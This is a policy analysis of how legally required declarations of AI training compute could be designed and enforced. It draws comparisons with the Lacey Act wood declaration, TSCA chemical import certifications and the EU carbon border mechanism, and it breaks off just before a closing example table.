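# Legal duties to declare the compute used for AI, and how far they can be enforced

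## What a compute declaration is and how compute is counted

A compute declaration is a statement to a public authority of how much computing power a company used, or has available, to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Duties to make one are recent. A 2023 US executive order told developers to notify the government of models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires notification starting at 10^25 operations. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, reports that the newer AI safety laws of California and New York also use the 10^26 threshold. Importers have made comparable declarations for longer, about wood, chemicals and, more recently, the carbon that foreign factories released in making the goods. Whether those older duties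 can serve as a model for compute declarations depends on what exactly a company declares and how it arrives at the number.

### The terms

Compute can mean the computing work done to train or run a model, measured in FLOP, or the hardware's capacity to do that work, measured in FLOP per second. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Training compute is the total FLOP performed by all the chips over the whole of training, counted by whatever rule the law sets.

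A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a legal duty begins. A declaration states facts, such as that a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The declarant is the person or company legally responsible for making the declaration and for its truth. A certification is a signed statement that the signatory meets a legal requirement or that the requirement does not apply, for example because none of the company's models exceeds the threshold. A certification may give the authority no figure to recalculate, in which case it is easy to file and a false one is hard to detect.

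### Four facts a law may ask for

A law that requires companies to declare "compute" without defining it could mean any of four things, and different companies hold the information. The compute used in a training run is a total in FLOP, which becomes final when training ends. The compute used to run models (inference) has no natural end, so it is better measured as a rate. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for a cap on the largest training runs and a US register of those above 10^25 FLOP, defines this rate as roughly the speed of the cluster doing the work. Hardware owned is a stock of chips. Capacity rented to a customer is set by contract, and the cloud provider that rents out the machines has the invoices.

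In practice, the company that uses AI chips is often not the one that owns them. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A duty that applied only to hardware owners would therefore produce filings from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, but almost nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's figure would also be hard to interpret, since Epoch AI notes that the company splits its chips between its laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, so a large stock of chips is weak evidence of a large training run.

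The same chips can train a model one month and serve it to users the next, so the hardware alone does not show what the compute was used for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open research question whether anyone can reliably sort computing jobs into training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

### Why regulators chose compute

Compute can be counted, and few companies have much of it. Heim and Koessler point out that training compute is a single number that is cheap to calculate, and that a developer can estimate it before training begins because a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned. It is also hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular test, but with a given method it cannot cut the training compute without getting a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. They put the computing bill at about $7 million for a run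 of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, using a rental price they call rather optimistic, so a threshold in this range spares universities and most start-ups.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and that large clusters are physical installations, which are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, so declarations from these five companies would cover most of it.

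### The objection from efficiency

Critics argue that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that it becomes a worse one as training gets more efficient. Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

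Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability over time, but the rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of four to eight from two families of Meta's Llama models, but one of its intervals runs from 1 to 10, and the method relies on the assumption that the rate is the same for small and large models. Even at a factor of four, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP would require about 6 × 10^24 two years later, which is below both the European and American thresholds.

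Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model and gets strong capabilities with a fraction of the FLOP. They conclude that any FLOP threshold will catch some low-risk models and miss some high-risk ones. A training total also leaves out the compute used to run the model, which affects what the model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of that compute, because a single score at one fixed budget does not characterise the model.

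Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. It identifies models that deserve a closer look, and the precautions each model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

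This seems right for models above the threshold, and it is more convincing for a duty to declare than for a duty to install expensive safeguards, since the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only has to do some paperwork. It does less to address dangerous models below the threshold, which no one examines unless the law has another way to reach them, as the EU's does by letting the Commission designate such a model itself. The dispute also leaves open whether a threshold should rise or fall. *The Closing Window* would lower it as efficiency improves, to cover any model that can do catastrophic harm. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would raise the EU's to 10^26, so that the regulator can concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. Their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds*, shares a short title and one author, Lennart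 Heim, with the 2024 paper. Whether a company can state its training compute truthfully depends more on how compute is counted than on where the threshold is set.

### One model, counted twice

There are two standard methods for counting compute, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware. Suppose a developer trained a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments into which software cuts text).

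The architectural method starts from what happens to each token. Passing it forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Passing the correction back takes about twice as many, so the whole step costs six operations per parameter:

6 × 500 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the active parameters. The formula is an approximation, but a close one. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

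The hardware method ignores the model and multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the share of that speed the run achieved (its utilisation) and by time. Suppose the developer used 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers; with the more precise 16-bit numbers common in training, the chip manages half of that, about 989 trillion:

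20,000 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 40% × 90 days ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The two results agree closely because the example's numbers were chosen to match. Across 23 real models, Erben and colleagues found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work in which the gap stayed within a factor of two. A gap of that size is tolerable for most models, since the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it is too large for the model in this example, because doubling 6 × 10^25 gives a figure above the American threshold.

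An outsider who wanted to redo the sums would need the following.

| Input | In the example | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 500 billion | The developer, and the public if it releases the model |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | The developer |
| Number and type of chips | 20,000 H100s | The developer, and the cloud provider if it rents them |
| Number format | 16-bit | The developer |
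| Top speed in that format | 989 trillion FLOP per second | Anyone with the chip's specification |
| Utilisation | 40% | The developer; a provider can estimate it |
| Duration | 90 days | The developer, and the cloud provider if it rents the chips |

The architectural method thus depends on facts that developers guard as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation partly for this reason, since a provider's billing records already contain much of the information it requires. But the provider would have to guess the utilisation, which is typically between 20% and 60% for language-model training. Over that range, the estimate for the same 90 days varies from 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The number format is a less obvious source of error. If the developer had trained with 8-bit numbers at the same 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and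 a declaration that used the 16-bit speed would report half of it.

The total also depends on how long the run lasts. The cluster in the example passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its fifteenth day and, if the run continues, reaches 10^26 after about 146 days. At 60% utilisation it would reach 10^26 around day 98. The cluster's top speed is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, a fifth of the 10^20 at which the cancelled US order required companies to report a cluster in its own right. A developer could therefore train a model above the model threshold on a cluster well below the hardware threshold.

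### What goes into the total

Neither formula specifies which work to include in the total, and there is no standard method for deciding. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text (pre-training) and then refine it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because refinement usually added only about 1% to the compute, and at most about 14% in the typical cases they knew of. A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all work that directly changes the final model's parameters, as well as work that produces training material specific to that model. Between the two papers, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, whose refinement took about 20% of the compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

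The study illustrates how much the choice can matter with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Working out each move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from the move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the work. The study would exclude failed experiments and the production of reusable synthetic data (training text written by other models), though it acknowledges that the AI Act's recitals mention synthetic data among the things to count. Unless the law specifies what to count, two declarants with identical models could honestly report different numbers.

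### Goods at a border and work already done

There seems to be no detailed published proposal to model compute declarations on import declarations, so the comparison with customs practice here is original analysis. The closest proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which would have the owners and users of large clusters declare what they own and what they use it for. But it concerns an agreement between states and does not start from trade in goods. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a national register of models that would record training compute, on the ground that developers can easily work it out from their hardware and training time.

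A declaration of training compute is harder to check than a customs declaration for physical goods. A customs officer can hold a container at the border, compare its contents with the paperwork and send a sample to a laboratory. Training ends weeks or months before anyone outside the company sees the resulting model, which is a file of numbers. Someone who has the file can count the parameters, but nothing visible in it records how many tokens were processed in training or how many chips ran for how long. Strong test results can suggest a large training run, but they become a less reliable sign as efficiency improves and smaller runs achieve the same results. The model also need not pass through customs, since users can reach it over a network from another continent.

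Some customs declarations resemble compute declarations more closely, because they cover facts that inspecting the cargo would not reveal, such as how much carbon was emitted in making a steel beam. These declarations depend on records kept far away by someone else, much as a compute declaration depends on the developer's logs. But the customs authority still has the beam and can refuse to release it until the paperwork is satisfactory.

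A compute duty would need some other point at which an authority, or someone acting for it, can refuse permission. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one option, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider checks that notification before granting access to the machines. This is fairly close to a border check, but it works only where the developer and the owner of the chips are separate companies. That is mostly the case for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get their compute from their parent companies.

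## The Lacey Act declaration for imported wood and plants

The Lacey Act requires US importers of wood and other plant products to declare which species a product contains and the country where the plant was harvested. A laboratory can sometimes confirm the species by testing the product. The country of harvest is harder to confirm from the wood alone, so it is the closer parallel to a compute total.

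### A ban and a declaration

Congress passed the Lacey Act in 1900 to stop poachers from killing game birds in one state and selling them in another. In 2008 Congress extended it to plants taken in breach of foreign law, including timber and the paper made from it. The guide *U.S. Lacey Act*, last updated in June 2026, calls the 2008 change the world's first ban on trade in illegally sourced wood products.

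The offence has two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses* (2025). First, someone harvests, possesses, transports or sells a plant in breach of a law concerning plants. Then someone, possibly a different person, imports, sells or buys it. The importer need not have broken the foreign law, and the original breach need not have been a crime where it happened. No foreign court needs to have ruled on the breach, but in a criminal case US prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

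The duty to declare is separate from the ban on importing illegally harvested wood, and it applies to legal wood too. An importer who brings in legal oak without a declaration breaks the law, and an accurate declaration does not make it lawful to import stolen oak. The form has no field for whether the harvest was legal, but investigators can use the species and country listed to identify which foreign laws to check. According to the official *Lacey Act Q&A*, archived in January 2009, Congress gave no official purpose for the declaration, though such documents generally serve to collect data and hold people accountable.

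### What goes on the form

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, is in charge of the form, which is called PPQ 505. The first part of APHIS's *PPQ 505 Plant and Plant Product Declaration Form* (2016) identifies the shipment by its customs entry number, container, bill of lading, manufacturer, importer and consignee. The second part has a line for each article or component, so a chair with oak legs and a beech seat would need two lines. Each line starts with the tariff code, followed by the facts that the Act itself requires.

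The scientific name means genus and species, such as *Quercus mongolica* for Mongolian oak, rather than just "oak". Some trades cannot easily supply it. Sawmills, for example, sell spruce, pine and fir together as one product, and APHIS accepts a shared code for the mixture. It also accepts codes for composite and recycled material, and for goods made before the 2008 amendments if the importer has tried and failed to identify the species.

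Value and quantity are ordinary customs facts, but the quantity declared here is the amount of plant material, with its unit of measure. The country of harvest is where the plant grew, which may not be where the product was made. *Minding your PPQs*, an article in the trade magazine Hardwood Floors, gives the example of American hickory that returns from Vietnam as flooring. For the recycled part of a paper product, the importer need only declare the average percentage of recycled content.

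The person who prepares the declaration, who may work for the importer or for a licensed customs broker, certifies under penalty of perjury that the information is true "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The statute requires filing "upon importation", and since January 2026 APHIS has accepted only electronic declarations.

APHIS's *Implementation of Revised Lacey Act Provisions* (2017) describes a monthly declaration that the agency also began to test in May 2009, for companies with routine shipments. The importer filed an estimate before the month began, was told to guess high on quantity and value, and reconciled the estimate with the actual shipments afterwards. A developer could similarly declare the estimated compute for a planned training run and correct the total when training ended.

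### Sixteen years of phasing in

The ban covered all these goods from May 2008, but APHIS enforced the declaration product by product. Plant material turns up in about 5,000 types of goods, and full enforcement would have produced over a million declarations a month, according to the agency's deputy administrator (*Testimony of Rebecca Bech*, 2013). The government therefore started in April 2009 with relatively simple goods for which importers could more easily find the information. By 2013, enforcement covered 447 tariff codes.

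Phase VII added several hundred more in December 2024. The list in APHIS's *Implementation of Revised Lacey Act Provisions* (2024) includes plywood, wooden beds, screwdrivers, umbrella handles and bee-keeping machinery. Products made wholly of composite material, such as particleboard, are not yet covered. According to its *PPQ 2023 Annual Report* (2023), APHIS left them to an eighth phase because their production is complex and they would probably need new rules.

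### Why paperwork is no defence

The *U.S. Lacey Act* guide describes the ban as fact-based rather than document-based. Wood from an illegally cut tree is illegal, whatever permits or sustainability certificates came with it. An importer who relied on a forged permit in good faith can still lose the wood.

The rest of the penalty depends on what the importer knew and how careful it was. The standard is due care, meaning the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the same circumstances. The maximum penalties are as follows.

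| Breach | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration missing or wrong | No knowledge | Civil penalty of $250 |
| Declaration missing or false | Knowing | Civil penalty of $10,000, or up to 5 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 (company: $500,000) |
| Trade in illegal wood | Took due care | Loss of the wood |
| Trade in illegal wood | Should have known | Civil penalty of $10,000, or up to 1 year in prison and a fine of $100,000 (company: $200,000) |
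| Import of illegal wood | Knew | Up to 5 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 |

Criminal fines can be higher if twice the gain or loss from the offence exceeds these amounts. The government can also seize goods imported without a proper declaration.

Importers are liable for the facts even if they hold certificates, which gives them a reason to find out where the wood came from. If the law accepted certificates as proof, importers would have a reason to collect them, including from officials who sell them. The drawback of liability for the facts is that no document can make an importer quite sure it has complied. Good records can still help show due care, which may determine whether the importer loses a shipment or faces a criminal charge.

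### How much checking there is

APHIS receives far more declarations than it could examine closely. Its annual reports for the last three fiscal years, including the *PPQ 2024 Annual Report* (2024) and the *PPQ 2025 Annual Report* (2025), contain the figures.

| Fiscal year | Declarations | Letters about errors | Declarations per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.5 million | More than 850 | About 1,800 |
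| 2024 | 2.7 million | 204 | About 13,000 |
| 2025 | 32.2 million | 251 | About 128,000 |

The 2025 total seems inconsistent with the 196% rise in daily declarations after Phase VII given in the same report. That rise is roughly a tripling and would give about 7 million declarations for the year. APHIS may have counted something different in 2025. Even with 7 million, it would have sent one letter for every 28,000 declarations.

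None of the three reports gives the share of declarations that staff reviewed, or the number of staff. The number of letters doesn't show that share, because reviewers send a letter only when they find an error. APHIS uses the letters to point out likely errors and request corrections, not to punish. Closer checks are rare. In 2024 APHIS and its partners completed five surveys and one audit of importers with suspect documents, and three of the companies received letters. In 2025 APHIS reviewed the papers of nine shipments of Brazilian timber, found errors and sent four letters.

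The programme has been short of money from the start. APHIS received no dedicated funds for it until fiscal year 2012, and in 2013 it had $716,000. Bech reported about 40,000 declarations a month at the time, so the budget was about $1.50 per declaration. That had to pay for staff, storage, public education and a new database.

The agency itself enforces only the declaration requirement. It passes data to the Justice Department, the Fish and Wildlife Service and customs, which investigate the trade itself. In 2025 its data supported 20 new and continuing investigations, and the agency made 10 referrals to a group of enforcement agencies that deals with timber. The declarations thus seem to serve more as records for investigators than as a way to screen imports, and they are most useful once someone already suspects an importer.

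Prosecutions are few. The *U.S. Lacey Act* guide lists eight major cases over imported timber and plant products between 2012 and May 2026. Penalties varied widely. Global Plywood and Lumber Trading paid a $5,000 fine and $200,000 in restitution to Peru in 2021, while Boise Cascade was fined $6.38 million in April 2026 for its part in a plywood scheme to avoid import duties. One case directly concerned the declaration form. In 2024, Tip the Scale LLC pleaded guilty to falsely declaring the species and harvest country of wood in cabinets and vanities.

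### Gibson Guitar and Lumber Liquidators

The best-known case began with wood for guitar fingerboards. Federal agents searched Gibson Guitar's premises in Tennessee in 2009 over ebony from Madagascar, and again in 2011 over ebony and rosewood from India. Both countries restricted exports of unfinished wood. According to the Justice Department, a Gibson employee had learned of Madagascar's restrictions on a trip there in 2008, but the company kept buying. The Indian dispute was about how to classify the wood, which determined whether India allowed its export. The papers for a June 2011 shipment described the wood inconsistently.

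Gibson avoided prosecution with an agreement in August 2012. It paid a $300,000 penalty and $50,000 to a conservation foundation, and it gave up its claim to the seized Madagascan ebony. The government acknowledged in the agreement that India's classification of fingerboard wood was unclear. Holding a company liable for the facts is hard to defend when the authorities cannot say clearly how the law treats them. The searches had caused a political reaction before the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lacey Act* (2012) reports that Congress reconsidered whether the 2008 amendments met the law's goals, and a bill of October 2011 would have changed them.

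Lumber Liquidators, a flooring retailer, is a plainer case of false declaration. It sold flooring that factories in China had made partly from Mongolian oak cut illegally in the Russian Far East. Prosecutors said the company had given both the wrong species and the wrong country, declaring some of this oak as Welsh oak from Germany and merpauh timber from Myanmar as mahogany from Indonesia.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, traced the flooring back through the Chinese supplier to Russian loggers, and federal agents searched the company's offices in 2013. Nobody had caught this by reading the forms at the port. Prosecutors also said that the company's imports alone exceeded the legal oak harvest under one Russian logging permit by more than 800%, so the permit could not have covered that much wood.

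In October 2015, the company pleaded guilty to a felony count of importing goods through false statements and to four Lacey Act misdemeanours for lack of due care. The Congressional Research Service puts the total penalty at nearly $14 million. The plea agreement also required a compliance plan, which the *U.S. Lacey Act* guide treats as a source on what due care involves.

### Testing the wood

Wood carries some evidence of its origin, so an outsider can check a claim long after the sale. For *Fraud and misrepresentation in retail forest products* (2019), Wiedenhoeft, Simeone and colleagues bought 73 products, including furniture, kitchen implements and musical instruments, from 29 large US retailers. They cut the products into 183 specimens and identified the wood from its cell structure, using a hand lens and a microscope. The laboratory staff saw the retailers' claims only after making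 provisional identifications.

Of the 73 products, 45 (62%) had at least one wrong claim. The species was wrong for 40 of them, and the type of product was wrong for 15, for example when a veneer was described as solid wood. The team thought that about a fifth of the wrong species claims could be honest mistakes.

The team compared the wood with what retailers told customers, so these figures do not give the error rate of import declarations. An importer may have declared the species truthfully even if the shop's label is false. The team also chose products sold as containing high-risk species, so they warn against applying the 62% to the whole market. Still, the study shows that large retailers were selling products under false species claims years after Congress passed the amendments.

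Examining wood under a microscope usually identifies the genus but not the species, and it rarely gives useful information about where the tree grew. Chemical tests may help determine the origin. In 2025, APHIS paid for a pilot that compared stable isotopes, which are variants of chemical elements whose proportions differ from place to place. The pilot showed the participating companies that the country of harvest given for some of their products was wrong.

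Expertise is even scarcer. Wiedenhoeft and colleagues surveyed American specialists and found that those who gave details together identified about 830 specimens a year. If they tripled their work, they could check perhaps 1,000 products a year, or about 0.001% of the 93 million pieces of wooden furniture imported in 2017. Five laboratories then took a test with 55 known specimens. The best identified the genus correctly for 76% of them and the worst for 6%, mainly because it attempted only ten. The other four correctly identified, on average, about half of the foreign woods they attempted, although they could skip any they did not recognise. Most of the laboratories tested would therefore not be good enough for a legal dispute over a tropical hardwood.

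### The effect on trade

The law seems to have affected imports even though checking at the border was weak. In a 2015 study of hardwood lumber and plywood imports, Jeffrey Prestemon, an economist at the US Forest Service, concluded that the amendments had raised prices and reduced quantities from countries suspected of illegal logging. American house-building collapsed in the same years, but a fall in demand alone would have lowered both prices and quantities. The higher prices suggest that suppliers had become more cautious or had left the market.

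This evidence supports the amendments as a whole. The ban and the declaration became law together, so it is hard to tell from the figures how much of the effect came from fear of prosecution and how much from the paperwork. The ban covered every plant product at once, but the declaration was phased in, so comparing products on different schedules might separate the two effects.

### What carries over to compute

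The most useful feature to copy is the ban on trading illegally sourced wood and plants. Importers lie about species because some wood is illegal or attracts higher import duties, and the ban lets prosecutors charge them with something more serious than a paperwork fault. Without it, the penalty for a missing form is $250. A compute declaration would likewise matter more if the law also required developers above the threshold to do something, such as test the model before release. The law could also copy the two-step offence by forbidding companies to sell or deploy a model that someone had trained in breach of a notification duty, including a foreign duty. It would then reach models that never pass through customs.

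If liability depended on the facts, a developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have crossed the American threshold even if an auditor had certified 9 × 10^25. This seems fairer to developers than to importers, because a developer ran the training itself and has the logs, while a flooring retailer has to find out what happened in a forest on another continent. A company that builds on someone else's model is closer to the retailer's position, so a standard of due care makes more sense for it. But the law would first have to define what counts towards the total, or it would invite the kind of dispute that Gibson had over its fingerboards.

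APHIS checks wood declarations only lightly, because it has millions of them and little money to review each one. A compute authority might receive a few dozen a year and could read them all, so the light checking under the Lacey Act is a weaker precedent for compute declarations than it looks.

Testing a product after its sale works for wood but not for AI compute. Wiedenhoeft and colleagues needed no one's permission to buy a chair and cut it up, and a campaign group or a competitor could do the same. The buyer of an AI service receives nothing comparable to test, and even someone with the model file cannot read the training compute from it. Compute declarations could, however, be checked for discrepancies similar to the excess oak on the Russian permit. An authority that knows how many chips a cluster contains can calculate the most work the cluster could have done in a year, and if the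 declared jobs account for only half of that, the authority can ask the owner about the rest.

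## Chemical certificates, carbon declarations and customs penalties

An importer of chemicals has less to declare than an importer of wood. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, the importer signs a single sentence stating either that the shipment complies with the Act or that the Act does not apply to it. An importer of steel into the European Union has to do much more, because it must account for the carbon dioxide that a foreign factory released. Declaring compute is more like declaring carbon than certifying chemicals, but a compute law could borrow from both systems.

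### One sentence per shipment

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers TSCA, but importers file their certifications with customs before it releases the goods. The wording is in *Reporting requirements*, section 12.121 of the customs volume of the Code of Federal Regulations. In a positive certification, the importer certifies that every chemical in the shipment complies with all applicable rules and orders under the Act. The negative certification reads: "I certify that all chemicals in this shipment are not subject to TSCA." The importer or its agent adds the name, phone number and email address of the person certifying. An electronic filing consists of those details and a code for the chosen certification.

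The positive sentence covers many rules. EPA's *TSCA Requirements for Importing Chemicals* lists them, including 90 days' notice before anyone imports a new chemical and special restrictions on substances such as asbestos and mercury. An importer who signs therefore claims to know what is in the shipment and to have checked it against these rules. *A Guide to Importing Chemical Substances Under TSCA*, an article by the US law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that about 14% of the substances on EPA's list of existing chemicals appear in the public version only under generic names, so the importer may have to ask its foreign supplier for the exact identity. A mistake made in good faith can still break the law, but under EPA's import policy, which is also in the Code of Federal Regulations, an importer whose files show real efforts to verify compliance may get a smaller civil penalty or none.

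Signing a chemical import certification costs very little. U.S. Customs and Border Protection estimated in *Toxic Substance Control Act Chemical Substance Import Certification Process Revisions* (2016) that it received about 2.5 million positive and 230,000 negative certifications a year. It estimated that adding the certifier's contact details would take three minutes and cost about $3 per certification, or at most $8.41 million a year for all filers. Those figures exclude the cost of finding out what the shipment contains, which is probably much larger for an importer who takes the signature seriously.

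### What a signed negative adds

If importers whose goods fall outside the Act could file nothing, a customs officer could not tell them apart from importers who had never heard of the Act or who were hiding a banned chemical. When the law requires a negative certification, the officer can detain a shipment that lacks one. Anyone who files a false one has made a false statement under penalty of perjury, and the certification gives customs that person's name and phone number.

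In 2016, importers objected to a draft rule that would have made them file negative certifications even for goods clearly labelled as pesticides, food or medicines, which other laws already regulate. Customs and EPA agreed with them, so importers now file a negative certification only for excluded goods that are not clearly identified as such. About one certification in twelve is negative.

A compute law could use the same positive and negative statements. A developer would certify either that it had trained a model above the threshold and met the duties that follow, or that none of its training runs had exceeded, say, 10^26 FLOP, counted as the law prescribes. Collecting negative statements from every software company would be worthless, so the law would need a simple test of who has to sign.

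Chip-hours would work for this. An Nvidia H100 running at 60% of its top 8-bit speed, which is about the best developers usually achieve, performs 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take at least 23 million H100-hours. The law could exempt any company that used fewer than 20 million H100-hours, or the equivalent on other chips, in any twelve months. Every other company would sign one of the two statements.

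The signature would matter most to developers close to the threshold. If a company's total was 9 × 10^25 FLOP under one reading of the counting rule and 1.1 × 10^26 under another, it could no longer stay silent, because a named person would have to choose a reading. The authority would also get a list of the companies that might cross the threshold next year. A negative declaration would be better if it also stated the total for the company's largest run, so that the authority could check it.

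### Few inspections

Customs does not read most of these certificates. It said one advantage of electronic filing was that the system could release shipments without manual review.

EPA has few inspectors of its own. *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act Responsibilities* (2010), a review by the agency's Office of Inspector General, counted 56 inspections under the core provisions of the Act in fiscal year 2008, down from 114 in 2005. The law applied to an estimated "hundreds of thousands" of firms and other entities. If there were 200,000, EPA inspected about one in 3,600 that year. Three regional offices had one full-time inspector each. The region with many of the large ports and the region with many of the chemical manufacturers had none. EPA had no complete list of the importers it was supposed to oversee, although inspectors thought importers were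 especially likely to break the rules.

The figure is old and covers all core inspections, so the number involving an import certificate may have been even smaller. The same watchdog found a similar problem with pesticides, which fall under a different law. *EPA Can Better Reduce Risks From Illegal Pesticides by Effectively Identifying Imports* (2017) warned that low rates of inspection and sampling might not deter harmful imports.

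The 2010 review traced TSCA's shortage of inspectors partly to its low fines. EPA put its enforcement staff where they would bring in the most money, and an official told the reviewers that it was hard to compete for resources with programmes that imposed fines of $10 million. If legislators treat compute declarations as mere paperwork and set small penalties, the agency in charge may have the same trouble getting staff.

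Outsiders have found some of the violations that EPA missed. A lawyer working on a class action alerted EPA that DuPont had failed to report the risks of a chemical. DuPont paid $10.5 million in 2005, the largest settlement under the Act at the time of the review. More recently, according to Beveridge & Diamond, campaign groups have used commercial databases to find chemical imports that they say nobody reported to EPA, and have sued the importers. One importer, Wego Chemical Group, reached an agreement with such a group in July 2025. In June 2026, EPA announced its own case against Wego, alleging, among other things, that the company broke the certification rule. An executive order of the same month aims to tighten customs enforcement in general, so the old inspection figures may understate the enforcement importers now face.

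Campaign groups would find it harder to do this for compute because there is no comparable public record of who rented which chips and for how long.

### Carbon that nobody can see

A certificate of compliance is little help when the law requires a quantity, as the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) does. CBAM charges importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser and a few other goods for the greenhouse gases released in making them, so that foreign producers bear a carbon cost similar to that of producers inside the EU. Among import declarations, this is the closest parallel to training compute, because the quantity is invisible in the product. Making two identical steel beams can produce very different emissions, depending on the furnace and its source of power.

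Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), an importer must first become an authorised CBAM declarant. After the end of each year, it declares the goods it imported and their embedded emissions, and surrenders one certificate for every tonne of carbon dioxide. It can base the declaration on the foreign plant's actual emissions ("actual values"), but an accredited independent verifier must then confirm the figures. The National Law Review notes that the calculation method stays close to the one used in the EU's own emissions trading system. Importers therefore had an established way to count emissions before they had to declare them, but there is no equivalent yet for compute.

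An importer that surrenders too few certificates must pay a penalty and still surrender the missing ones. The regulation that created the mechanism ties this penalty to the one in the emissions trading system, which is €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation.

Small importers are exempt from CBAM. SCS Global Services' *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification*, a guide by a company that sells verification, explains that the EU replaced an earlier test based on the value of each shipment with a threshold of 50 tonnes a year. An importer could get under a per-shipment limit by splitting a large order into small parcels, but splitting the order doesn't reduce the annual total.

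Most compute thresholds apply to a single model, which is closer to the test the EU gave up. A developer could describe one long training run as two shorter ones. An annual total for the whole company would remove that option, but it would also catch companies that train many small models. An annual total is therefore better for deciding who must sign a certification than for deciding which models need extra safeguards.

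CBAM provides little evidence yet about false declarations, including how common they will be. Its trial phase ended on 1 January 2026, when importers became liable to buy certificates as well as to report, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*. But VATupdate's *Key CBAM Changes for EU Importers Effective January 2026* (2025) gives February 2027 as the start of certificate sales and 30 September 2027 as the deadline for the first annual declaration. As of October 2026, importers are still accumulating obligations that they have not had to pay for.

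The Commission is also still correcting the rules. A regulation of July 2026, available on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, adds emission values missing from the original tables, including some for iron alloys from Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Commission acted against cheating without waiting for evidence of it. EY's *European Commission publishes provisional Implementing Acts and their Annexes regarding CBAM* (2025) lists stronger measures against circumvention in a package the Commission published two weeks before the charges began.

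### Default values for missing records

Many foreign plant operators have no usable emissions data or will not share it. An importer can then use a default value, which the Commission sets for each product and country of origin. The National Law Review explains that most defaults include a mark-up because an individual plant may emit more than its national average, and that the mark-up rises over time. An importer that uses a default does not need a verifier.

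In an invented example, the importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel from a plant that emits 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The default value is 2 tonnes, which a 10% mark-up raises to 2.2. The importer surrenders 1,500 certificates if it has verified data and 2,200 if it doesn't. At €75 per certificate, verified data save it €52,500, less the verifier's fee.

If the plant emits 2.6 tonnes, however, the importer needs 400 fewer certificates if it has no data. A default encourages record-keeping only when actual emissions are below it. A default close to the average would therefore attract the dirtiest producers, and the mark-up reduces the number of plants that benefit from using it.

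A default for compute should therefore be near the top of the plausible range. The authority could start with the number of chips and the length of the run, and assume the least favourable value for anything the developer cannot document. In the earlier example of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days, the declared total would depend on the developer's records as follows.

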